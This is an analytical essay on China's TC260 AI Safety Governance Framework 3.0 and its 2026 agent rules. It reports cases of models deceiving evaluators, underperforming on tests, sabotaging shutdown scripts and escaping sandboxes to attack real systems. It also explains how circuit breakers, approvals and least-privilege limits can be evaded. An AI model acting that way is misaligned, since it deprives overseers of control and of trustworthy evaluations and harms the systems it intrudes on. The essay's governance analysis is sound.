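TC260 begins the preface to Framework 3.0 by saying that, over the previous year, models had become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, and that AI was moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It expects this to make cyberattacks more automated and to carry the risks of computer networks into the physical world. Taking what it calls a longer view, it says AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

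TC260 states as fact that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, but leaves open whether it will escape human control. Readers can miss this distinction in translation. The summary above *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column in The Korea Times, says the framework warns that AI "may show" this trend, but the Chinese phrase, 已显现出, means "has already shown".

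The committee gives no evidence for this claim. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* collects some relevant figures from American companies. One developer reported that AI was writing over four-fifths of its new code by May 2026, and that its model was leading 26 percent of the company's own research and development work by August. Another expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The companies' own figures make it quite likely that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building AI, which self-acceleration would require. They do not measure how much sooner each new generation arrives as a result, and people still led most of the tasks at the first company. "Trend" is a reasonable word, though "already" perhaps slightly overstates the evidence.

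In Framework 2.0, published in 2025, TC260 described a sudden leap without saying what would cause it. Recursive self-improvement is a possible cause. If models help build better models, and those help build still better ones, progress could speed up faster than regulators expect, even if no model becomes conscious or wants power.

### Framework 3.0: changes to the principles

In the opening paragraph of the principles, TC260 calls for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Framework 1.0 contains no similar call. The wording is still cautious. "Study" is 研究, the word officials have used for years about an AI law that has yet to appear, and the paragraph does not define catastrophic risk. If TC260 follows Hong's examples, the term would cover weapons of mass destruction as well as AI that nobody can stop. Earlier in the sentence that calls for this study, the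 committee makes innovation in AI the "first priority".

The opening paragraph of Framework 1.0 also included the aim of safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which TC260 left out of the equivalent paragraph in Framework 3.0. National security is still in the first principle, and the risk chapter has an entry on foreign export controls, so the omission does not mean that the committee has replaced its concern about foreign powers with concern about machines. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

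The first principle has changed too. In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. In 2026 it added risks to "human survival and development". Hong had used this phrase to explain the principle on loss of control, and it now also appears in a principle that is mainly about tolerance towards new technology.

TC260's loss-of-control principle opens with a more immediate danger than machines that compete with humanity: "prominent risks such as loss of control over the behaviour of agents". TC260 added this example; Xi gave none in his Shanghai speech two months earlier. Much of the rest of the principle follows that speech. It lists the same measures (laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response), and repeats his warning against abuse and malicious use and his aim of keeping AI always under human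 control.

### Framework 3.0: deception as a model defect

The most important new clause on loss of control is 2.1.1(d), "behaviour departs from expectations". TC260 lists it among the inherent safety risks of models, after false output, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks that use malicious instructions. TC260 says a model may break rules, gain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and bypass safety protections to complete a task or reach a goal. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse a user's instructions.

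The idea of a model acquiring outside resources comes from the 2024 scenario, where it was the first step towards a contest with humanity. This clause treats it as a product flaw. The clause doesn't mention self-awareness or a desire for power, and the behaviour requires neither, because the model is trying to complete the task someone gave it. A neighbouring clause gives a possible cause, which is that a model may fail to absorb the safety rules it is supposed to follow if developers do too little safety alignment in training.

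The change of class matters because each class in the frameworks has its own remedies, and developers are largely responsible for fixing inherent risks. TC260 can write a technical standard with pass-or-fail tests for a model that exceeds its permissions, but it would find it much harder to write one for an AI that seeks to rule the world.

Rebecca Arcesati suggested that the reference to "inherent risks" in Xi's speech might show concern about flaws in the design of models. TC260 uses the same Chinese term for the class of risks that includes deception and disobedience, which makes her suggestion more plausible. It doesn't prove it, because the class also includes badly labelled training data and chip shortages.

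In clause 2.1.1(d), TC260 uses a neutral phrase for a model that deceives its evaluators. Neither the clause nor its accompanying box uses the alarming word *shikong* (loss of control). That word does appear in a clause on robots, where it refers to a single machine that goes out of control in a warehouse, on a production line or among connected vehicles, and whose fault may spread to the rest of the group.

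*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature had no definition of loss of control for AI. It distinguishes between a system failing to work according to set rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. By this distinction, a model that breaks out of a test but stops when an engineer cuts the power is out of control only in the first sense. A model that disables its shutdown script also begins to take away the engineer's ability to manage it.

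Box 1, on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", describes cases of both kinds, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. In some, models disabled their shutdown scripts or deliberately did worse in tests. In others, models trying to raise a test score used vulnerabilities or configuration errors to break out of isolation and intrude into real systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety constraints fail, help models evade human intervention and lead to abuse of system permissions. It sees a new challenge to people's ability to control and interrupt a model's operation, and to the validity of safety evaluations. Unreliable evaluations may be the most awkward problem for a regulator. A company that cannot stop a model knows it has a problem, but it may release a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the evaluation report will be good.

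### Framework 3.0: agents that attack by themselves

Clause 2.2.3(c) covers agents that attack other systems during a legitimate task. TC260 places it in the application class, under the effects of AI on cybersecurity, and writes that in serious cases such attacks could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

The clause refers to a "legitimate task", so unlike in ordinary hacking, nobody intends an attack. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Zhang Hongjiang, a distinguished visiting professor at Tsinghua, told a forum on 24 September that a model without malice may do destructive things to complete a task, and that the Hugging Face intrusion was an example. Checking the customer's intentions, a sensible defence against criminals, would therefore not help in such cases.

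The two clauses just before it are about human enemies. One covers attackers who can now launch a complex operation by describing it in ordinary language, and the other covers defences that may fail against adaptive attacks because they rely on fixed rules and known attack patterns. TC260 adds there that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, which applies more naturally to rival states than to rogue agents. Putting all of this under one heading makes sense for people defending a network, who may not know for some time whether a person or an agent is attacking them, but the difference matters a great deal to whoever runs the agent.

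In Box 2, TC260 explains how a mistake in a model's reasoning can become an attack. Developers give agents access to networks and files and let them run programs. If behavioural limits, sandbox isolation or real-time monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. TC260 reports that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own, broken out of the test environment and connected to outside networks. The box doesn't distinguish between simulated attacks that researchers asked for, which show skill, and breakouts that nobody asked for, which show misbehaviour and are the only loss of control of the two.

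### How much has actually been observed

Readers of Framework 3.0 could easily conclude that loss of control has moved from speculation to observed behaviour, and they would be right about the intrusion into real systems. The UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, a week after the framework. According to the summary of the brief in Sina's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), the agents in the July incident broke out of isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Box 1 attributes deceiving evaluators and breaking out to different models, but in July the two apparently happened together, which is worse than anything in the box.

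The National Law Review adds that the agents were trying to pass a test they believed they would otherwise fail, and that the developer noticed nothing until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking the attack. This closely matches TC260's account, including the motive of improving a test result. Chinese regulators clearly had such cases in mind. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems.

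The evidence on shutdown is weaker. TC260 names no model or developer, but its description closely resembles an experiment that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025. The researchers gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This is worrying, but the researchers had designed the test to provoke such behaviour, and o3 may have done it only because its training rewarded finishing problems. The experiment gives no evidence that o3 could have stopped a determined engineer from switching it off.

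TC260 is fairly careful about this, referring to "individual models" in Box 1 and writing in clause 2.1.1(d) that models "may" behave in these ways. All its cases come from other people's reports, and it identifies none as Chinese. A Chinese developer could therefore read Box 1 as a list of other developers' problems, which would be a mistake if Chinese companies train their agents much as American companies do.

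TC260 still treats AI that competes with humanity for control as hypothetical in 2026, as it did in 2024. In the introduction to the risk chapter, it writes that AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics "might even" include escape from human control, and it keeps this risk in the derivative class. Since 2024 it has separated out the parts that researchers can now observe, such as acquiring resources without permission, and described them as defects of present models. This seems to me better than the single scenario of 2024, because an engineer can work on deception and sandbox escapes without first deciding whether machines will ever seek power.

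The Chinese text also gives more space to agents than to escape from human control. Its appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to about nine pages, while escape from human control shares a section of about two pages on derivative risks with jobs, resources and ethics. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the AI law scholar Wen Yuheng explains the focus on agents by saying that models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks on their own, so what an agent does online now has effects in the physical world. He considers this a structural shift in governance and doesn't mention machines taking over in the article.

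Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says in Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that experts in China and the US largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". This seems closer to the truth than the sharper contrast in OhmyNews, which argues that Americans see the risk as technology escaping from humans, while China sees it as technology escaping from the order of state and society. The frameworks contain plenty to support the OhmyNews view, including entries on illegal content and "cognitive warfare", but the behaviour in Box 1 would worry an American safety researcher for the same reasons that TC260 gives.

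People who helped draft Framework 3.0 have mostly discussed it in terms of testing. In the week of its release, CCTV News published remarks by staff of both institutions that the CAC had named. Wang Zhiwei of the Data and Technology Support Centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies described tests that change as the technology does, and a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Neither mentioned models that deliberately do worse when they detect a test, although such a model could mislead the company, the outside verifier and the regulator.

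## Official countermeasures: human approval, emergency stops, risk grades and testing

Each TC260 framework lists risks and then remedies. Section 3 of Framework 3.0 sets out technical measures, sorted into the same three classes as the risks. Section 4 covers the work of governments and industry, such as safety management and regulatory sandboxes. Section 5 gives guidelines for developing a model, building it into a product, and running and using that product. The guidance is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that companies that follow it can expect more trust from customers.

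Many of the remedies are ordinary good practice in software. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the guidelines of Framework 2.0 alone. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, companies that deploy it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs. Returning to an earlier version helps with a misbehaving model only if that version lacks the fault, and logs help only if they are stored where the model cannot edit them.

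### Human approval at critical stages

An appendix to Framework 2.0, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", lists human control first. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 asks for a human control system at the critical stages of an AI system so that people "retain the final decision-making authority".

To meet this requirement, someone has to decide which steps are critical before the system goes into use, and the developer has to build software that stops at those steps and waits for human approval. An agent that handles a company's payments, for example, could prepare a transfer by itself, but the payment software would hold it until a clerk had checked the amount and the recipient. OhmyNews reports that TC260's Framework 3.0 applies this idea to agents by asking for human approval of high-risk operations.

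Human approval works only if the list of critical steps is complete. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish its task will not ask for approval first, because nobody thought to list break-ins. Approval therefore needs a second rule that bars the agent from doing anything not on the list.

The person approving also needs accurate information and enough time. If the model writes the summary the clerk reads, the clerk relies on the model to describe its own actions honestly. People who approve hundreds of steps a day tend to start approving everything. In a power grid, there may be no time to ask for approval, because protective equipment has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Engineers can only control decisions that fast by setting limits in advance.

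The principles for trustworthy AI also have a diplomatic purpose. Hong Yanqing told China Daily that Framework 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms, and he named trustworthy AI as one of the concepts on which countries agree. The principles, which take up about two pages in Appendix 3 of Framework 3.0, include the items on national sovereignty and on not having to take sides. These are demands on governments and, unlike an approval step, would be hard for a developer to build into a product.

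### Circuit breakers, one-click control and manual fallback

Someone has to be able to stop an agent that does something harmful without approval. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" in Framework 2.0. These are only examples, so companies can choose the design, but both terms have a fairly clear meaning in engineering.

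A circuit breaker uses monitoring software to suspend an AI agent, without human approval, when it passes a set limit. Engineers choose what to measure, which might be the number of files the agent deletes in a minute or its connections to unknown addresses. This works only if dangerous behaviour shows up in the chosen measurement, and a model that hides what it is doing might stay just below the limit.

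One-click control lets a person halt or restrict the whole system with a single command. This is useful when many copies of an agent are running and closing them one by one would take too long. But it only works if somebody notices the problem in time, which the developer in the July 2026 incident did not.

The system's operator would normally control both mechanisms, with the developer's help if the model runs on the developer's computers. Both are also attractive targets for enemies, including foreign powers, because anyone who steals the credentials for the emergency stop of a hospital or a power company can shut it down whenever they choose.

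Stopping a system can do damage even when the right person does it. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts and withdrew them within a week because the halts seemed to speed up the selling. Similarly, an AI agent stopped halfway through rerouting electricity may leave the grid in a worse state than if it had finished.

TC260 partly addressed this in Framework 1.0, which advised users in key sectors to keep human supervision and to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. A manual fallback does not depend on how the model behaves. It also makes an emergency stop easier to use, because a hospital that can still take bookings by telephone will be less reluctant to switch off its AI assistant. But it requires staff who remember how to do the work, and there will probably be fewer of them as companies rely more on AI.

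### Five grades of risk

TC260 wants safeguards to match risk, so it does not expect every chatbot to have the same safeguards as a power station. China already had this aim in October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for tests by level of risk and for graded management, according to Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong in *迈向敏捷治理* (2026), an article on AI in schools.

Framework 1.0 contained only the general idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, TC260 began to grade risks and named three factors: the application scenario (where people use the system and for what), the level of intelligence (how capable and independent the system is) and the scale of application (how widely people use it). TC260 kept all three in the principles of Framework 3.0, where it says that the grade should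 determine the countermeasures.

SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The upper four appear to be the grades Chinese authorities already use for accidents and other emergencies, so officials should find them familiar. The five grades were already in the edition before Framework 3.0, although OhmyNews lists them as new in 3.0.

The formal standard is moving more slowly than the frameworks. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it in September 2025 and published a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a business information service, a developer or operator would first classify an application by its scenario, task and level of intelligence. Tasks include generating content, supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously. The company would then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm across five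 domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The highest grade in any domain would become the grade of the whole application.

The draft's three headings for classification replace scale with the type of task. Scale probably still counts when a company estimates severity, since a fault that reaches more people usually does more harm.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* both give 13 September 2027 as the last day for comments. China Briefing infers from this 14-month period that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. But the year may be a mistake, because Chinese standards committees usually allow 60 days for comments, and 60 days after 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. The standard could be ready in 2027 if comments close in 2026, but 2028 is more likely if they close in 2027.

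Standards of this type are normally recommended rather than mandatory, but China Briefing expects regulators to use this one as a benchmark, and state-owned companies may write it into their tenders before any law requires it. It could later become the basis for stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements, which do not yet exist, for applications in the higher grades.

### Grading two systems: an illustration

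In this hypothetical example, which no Chinese authority has graded, a hospital group and an electricity company each build an agent on the same model. Both agents plan and act without step-by-step instructions, and each serves about two million people.

| | Hospital booking assistant | Agent controlling part of a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Same model, same independence | Same model, same independence |
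| Scale of application | Two million patients | Two million electricity users |
| Nature of application | Makes, moves and cancels appointments | Opens and closes switches, moves load between lines |
| Worst plausible result | Missed treatment, leaked patient records | Long blackout, damaged equipment, deaths |
| Plausible grade | Considerable | Major or extremely serious |

The two systems differ only in the nature of their application. The hospital can correct most wrong bookings by phone, so booking errors alone might justify a grade of "moderate". A leak of two million patients' records would be worse. Under the CAC's rules on cybersecurity incidents, a leak affecting a million people is already in the second-lowest of four severity grades, which corresponds to "considerable" here. The strictest domain decides the grade, so the booking assistant would be graded "considerable" because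 of its data. The grid agent would get a higher grade because of the physical harm it could cause, even if its mistakes were much rarer.

A hospital assistant serving a larger network of 20 million patients might move up a grade because of its records, but it would probably still rank below a system that can turn off the electricity.

The higher grade would justify human approval for planned switching, automatic limits on fast actions, a stop control outside the agent's software and regular practice in running the grid by hand. The booking assistant might need only approval for mass cancellations, access limited to the records it uses, and a staffed telephone line. In July 2026, TC260 also invited participants to draft documents on AI use in particular sectors, starting with finance, healthcare and broadcasting, China Briefing reports. One of these documents would cover the booking assistant,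 but the grid agent would not be covered until there was one for the electricity sector.

This result is sensible for ordinary faults but less convincing for loss of control, because the grade depends largely on the application's purpose. The agents that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0 attacked other systems while carrying out legitimate tasks. If the booking assistant has broad access to the hospital's network and its model tends to break rules, it could do far more harm than its purpose suggests. A company grading it honestly might never consider that risk, because booking software isn't meant to attack other systems.

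A model still in the laboratory is harder to grade. It has no customers and is used only in tests, so two of the three factors would suggest a low risk even if the model is extremely capable. The agents in the July incident were in this position. In Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold. A rule like that could cover a powerful model before anyone has found a use for it, but China's binding rules on AI contain no such threshold.

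Risk grading is also difficult because it depends on estimates of probability. AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking is reasonable for planning this year's work, but an irreversible danger needs preparation while it is still unlikely. And when a grading scheme multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, the result can be almost anything, depending on the probability assumed.

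### Who tests AI systems, and which tests are compulsory

Officials also rely on tests to check whether the safeguards work. Li Yangchun described three layers of testing to CCTV News: companies' own assessments, outside verification and checks by regulators. The framework makes none of them compulsory. Li also wants routine assessments at set stages and emergency tests after an incident.

The 2023 measures on generative AI make a security assessment and algorithm filing compulsory for public chatbots. TC260's technical standard sets the pass marks for the assessment. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

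The local cyberspace office then tests the model with its own questions before the filing can go through. In practice, public chatbots must therefore undergo both a company assessment and a check by the regulator. China Briefing reports more than 700 registered generative models by the end of 2025 and another 48 services in March 2026. This is a large testing operation, but it mainly tests content.

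Third-party verification is generally voluntary. Many companies pay for help with the filing, and China Briefing puts the price at 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for each generative AI service. That is probably enough for documents and a set of test questions, but it would hardly pay for a team to spend weeks trying to make a capable agent deceive them.

Some independent work covers more serious dangers. The think tank mentioned in AI Safety in China also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This misuse test shows whether a model refuses to help a criminal, not whether it obeys its operator.

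Companies have also made safety commitments. An industry alliance published a set in December 2024, and an updated set, announced in Shanghai in July 2025, added a commitment to prevent risks from frontier AI. ITHome reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and verification tests. In January 2026 CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was becoming harder. Sheehan and Singer think that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

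Chinese developers often publish open-weight models, which outside researchers with enough computing power can download and test without the developer's permission. These researchers can choose situations that the developer did not think of, and other laboratories can repeat their experiments. TC260 says in Framework 3.0 that the safety mechanisms of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are hard for outsiders to audit and verify. However, outside testing of open-weight models can begin only after release, and even with access to the parameters, researchers still have to find the conditions that bring out a model's behaviour.

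China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Outlook India, so developers remain largely responsible for overseeing their systems in the months before release.

Chinese regulators can demand more, as they plan to do for self-driving cars. In June 2026 the industry ministry published the final draft of a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, Xinhua reported. Inspectors would examine the manufacturer's safety file, check its safeguards and run tests to confirm the results. The proposed start date is 1 July 2027. Regulators can withhold type approval from a car and test it on a road, and they know roughly what safe driving looks like. For a general-purpose model, they would first have to agree on what to measure. The mandatory standard for agents, still in preparation, may be the first real attempt to do so.

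### Regulatory sandboxes

TC260's Framework 3.0 has a subsection on regulatory sandboxes, which relax some of the rules for a company while officials watch. Confusingly, TC260 uses the same word, *shaxiang* (沙箱), for the isolated environment in which engineers test a model, which limits what the software can do.

In a typical scheme, a company applies to test a new product, and the regulator allows a trial for a fixed period, often with a limited number of customers. The company reports problems as they occur. When the period is over, the regulator lets the company expand, asks for changes or stops the trial. China's central bank has run such a scheme for financial technology since 2019.

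TC260 wants AI sandboxes to allow for mistakes and their correction. It calls the wider approach 随行伴跑, roughly "running alongside". OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes in Framework 3.0 have entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exempting companies from liability. In November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC also promised sandboxes sector by sector, according to Báo Mới.

Sandboxes are mainly a tool for promoting innovation, but they could help with control. An official who follows a trial of hospital agents for six months will see near misses that no company has to report today. The regulator could also make entry conditional on an emergency stop and protected logs, which the framework only recommends. But if the exemption from liability covers damage from an agent that ignored its limits, the company has less reason to prevent that damage. The exemption should probably depend on prompt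 reporting and on safeguards that worked as promised.

### When a model refuses to stop

An emergency stop works only if the system obeys it or cannot tamper with it. In the cases of refused shutdown that TC260 reports, the stop was a script that the model could change.

A better design keeps the controls separate from the agent. The operator can withdraw the agent's passwords and digital keys so that other systems stop accepting its requests. A cloud company can end the process from software that the agent cannot reach, or block its network connection. As a last resort, someone can cut the power. These steps don't require the agent to cooperate, but they work only if it has not gained access to the controls as well.

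The official texts contain several parts of this answer. Sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring operate outside the model, and TC260 partly blames weaknesses in them for autonomous attacks. According to OhmyNews, TC260 also advises organisations in Framework 3.0 to revoke an agent's credentials and end any processes still running when they retire it. These steps would also be useful in an emergency. The manual fallback in Framework 1.0 lets people continue the work by hand afterwards.

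TC260 does not claim to have solved the problem. A model may obey an emergency stop in every trial because it has detected the test, so successful trials can mislead operators. Testing the external controls on the assumption that the model will resist is safer.

These measures should work quite well against an agent that runs on one company's computers and misbehaves visibly. They would be much weaker against a model that had copied its parameters to a server abroad before anyone noticed. The copy could keep running even if the original operator revoked every password, and stopping it would require help from the server's owner and perhaps from another government.

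The Cybersecurity Law already requires operators of critical information infrastructure to rehearse their emergency plans regularly. The company running the power grid in the illustration could use these rehearsals for a realistic test, in which engineers assume that the agent ignores the stop command, cut it off from outside and run the grid by hand. The law does not mention that case, so for now the company can leave it out.

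## Rules for AI agents

Chinese officials' most specific instructions for keeping AI under human control concern agents. An agent acts through accounts, permissions and software tools that someone has to grant it. An official can therefore ask a company which account an agent uses, what it may change there, who approves its riskier steps and who cancels its access when the work ends. It is much harder to ask such precise questions about what a model intends.

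The government also wants agents to be widely used. In August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for new smart devices, agents and similar applications, as an official notes in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The agencies responsible for controlling agents must therefore also promote their use, and they pursue both aims in the same documents.

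### The joint policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents. The newsletter Sinocism has published Chinese text with an English translation. The three bodies define agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition sets no threshold for computing power, skill or number of users, so it fits both an assistant that orders lunch on a phone and a laboratory agent that hunts for software vulnerabilities. The same sentence calls agents an important form of AI products and services, and much of the policy is about getting products into use. The financial news site cnyes, in *中國三部門聯合發表新規*, counts 19 uses that the three bodies want to promote, including smart manufacturing,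 financial risk control and government services.

The policy treats loss of control as a practical problem. In the Q&A, the Cyberspace Administration of China official says that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions have led to leaks of private data, unauthorized operations and 行为失控, "loss of control over behaviour". A Reuters report in The Standard gives the policy's term as "operational loss of control". Both phrases fit the mildest sense of *shikong*, in which an agent exceeds its instructions. In September TC260 used the same Chinese words in Framework 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control, so that part of the framework may well come from this policy on commercial products.

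The three bodies sort the risks into inherent risks, supply-chain risks and application risks, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*. A separate class for the supply chain makes sense because companies often build agents from another firm's model and plug-ins written by strangers. The commentary's examples are poisoned or counterfeit components. By contrast, TC260's entry on supply-chain risk in Framework 3.0 is about foreign governments cutting off chips and software.

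The policy also lists four abilities for dealing with an agent that misbehaves: discovering the behaviour, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. Suppose an office agent starts deleting files that it should only sort. Monitoring software has to detect the unusual number of deletions. A person or a program can then pause the task, withdraw the agent's permission to change files, and restore the lost ones from a backup. Recovery is a useful addition to the emergency stops that TC260 proposed in 2025, which don't by themselves repair damage already done. However, it can do very little about some kinds of damage, such as a leaked database.

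According to The Standard, the rules require developers to improve these abilities. In the text Sinocism published, the four verbs appear in a paragraph on software tools for building and running agents. They describe the purpose of developing better ways to detect abnormal behaviour. The paragraph does not specify who must build these tools and sets no deadline or penalty. The Chinese adjective for the behaviour is 非合规 ("non-compliant"), so the tools also need a rule to compare the agent's behaviour against.

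Under the policy, users should also know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, The Standard reports. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight, for example, could see the price and conditions before the agent pays. This does much less for outsiders, because a company whose computer system is entered by someone else's agent is not the agent's user and has no say over its decisions.

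### What binds and what encourages

Very little of the May policy binds companies directly. In English, state media call it guidance (Xinhua, 2026, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*; Tang, 2026, *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*). The policy mostly uses verbs such as "strengthen", "support" and "encourage". Lower-ranking officials have to act on these by drawing up a system of standards and speeding up work on how agents connect to other software. The policy encourages companies to follow the standards.

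The three bodies devote one sentence to supporting mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. These standards are the most promising route to binding rules, since companies in those fields would have to obey them once they took effect.

Existing law applies to companies whether or not the policy mentions it. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a customer-service agent that is meant only to look up orders but has permission to issue refunds, and issues them. The company could face claims for breach of contract or for failing to set sensible limits on permissions.

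According to cnyes, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and build the trust needed for wide use. This is plausible, but much of the clarity will have to come from standards that officials have not finished.

Shortly before the May policy, the authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. The Manus decision concerned foreign ownership, whereas the May policy's safety provisions would apply to a misbehaving agent regardless of who owned it.

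### An agent's life cycle in Framework 3.0

TC260 gives more practical detail in Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0, its risk management framework for agents. The main text lists four groups of risks. An agent may misuse its identity or permissions, misunderstand its task, call a tool that someone has tampered with, or rely on false or contaminated memories. The appendix follows an agent from creation to retirement. OhmyNews compares this to the way a company manages an employee, from hiring them, delegating authority and approving important decisions to handling the formalities when they leave.

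The company starts by giving each agent a unique identity with its own credentials, according to Sina. If an agent works through an employee's account instead, the log shows the employee's name even when the agent acted. When the agent has its own account, security staff can see what it did and suspend it without locking out the employee. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told Sina that identities help people prevent risks and trace which agents took part in an event.

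The agent then receives only the permissions its task needs, a rule engineers call least privilege. A hospital's booking assistant, for example, could change appointments but not open the payroll system. If it made a mistake or an attacker took it over, the damage would stay within the appointments system. The Mondaq commentary describes how access control can fail if an administrator's agent keeps a powerful credential in its memory. An ordinary user could later get the agent to create an account that the user had no right to create.

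Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, is a weaker protection when the agent looks for more access on its own. The limits, like an emergency stop, therefore have to be enforced by systems that the agent cannot change, because a written instruction to stay within its permissions is not enough.

The same problem arises with human approval. Sina reports that TC260 wants mandatory approval steps at key decision points. "Mandatory" means that the agent cannot skip the step, not that companies have a legal duty to install it. Many companies only tell the model to ask before doing anything risky, according to another Mondaq article, *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*. The article warns that a model may lose track of this instruction during a long task, confuse it with other text, or follow a contrary instruction planted by an attacker. Even without these problems,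 the agent can carry out the action by mistake if the software leaves the tool needed for it available.

The author's solution is software that refuses a high-risk action by default until the right person approves it. What counts as high risk depends on the action:

| Agent's action | Who decides, in the Mondaq article |
|---|---|
| Searching public information, drafting text | The agent may proceed, with logs and later spot checks |
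| Exporting customers' personal data | The business, legal, compliance and security teams |
| Paying money or confirming a purchase | At least two approvals, or a special approval |
| Changing live software or access rights | IT and security staff; senior managers for major changes |
| Deleting logs or raising its own permissions | In principle, the agent may never do this by itself |

The last row is the most relevant to loss of control, because an agent that can erase its records or extend its own access can defeat most of the other safeguards.

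Identities and approvals are of little use in an investigation without a record, but neither OhmyNews nor Sina mentions logging in its summary of the appendix. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A connection log can show that an agent contacted a server, but usually not which instruction it was following or who approved the step. The Mondaq commentary warns that a company that cannot prove who authorized an action may lose a dispute over it.

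The life cycle ends when the company withdraws the agent's credentials, because a forgotten agent with a valid password may keep working, and a thief may find the password. Companies already struggle to close the accounts of former employees. Agents will probably make this harder, since a company may create hundreds of them for tasks that last a few minutes, so companies will have to automate the withdrawal.

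OhmyNews concludes that China has redefined the agent as an actor inside an organisation rather than a tool, but this overstates the law. An agent owns nothing and cannot pay compensation, and a Chinese court would look for the company or person responsible. The comparison with staff also fails on the point that matters most for control, because an employee, unlike an agent, usually has something to lose by breaking the rules.

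TC260 had addressed many of the same issues before September. On 1 July it released a practice guideline on assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drew on it for a checklist in August. PCPD (2026) advises organisations and individuals to get installation files from official sources, check that the files are genuine, and avoid agents with significant and unreasonable security risks. This is good advice for people who install agents, but it barely addresses developers' own tests.

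### The identity standard

The authorities have also begun to standardise agents' identities. On 26 June 2026 the state standards administration presented GB/Z 185-2026, a series of documents on connecting agents to one another. The documents cover the overall architecture and how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another, communicate and call tools. The prefix GB/Z marks them as national technical guidance, which is voluntary. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* counts seven documents, while 马爱平's news report *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* counts eight. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May.

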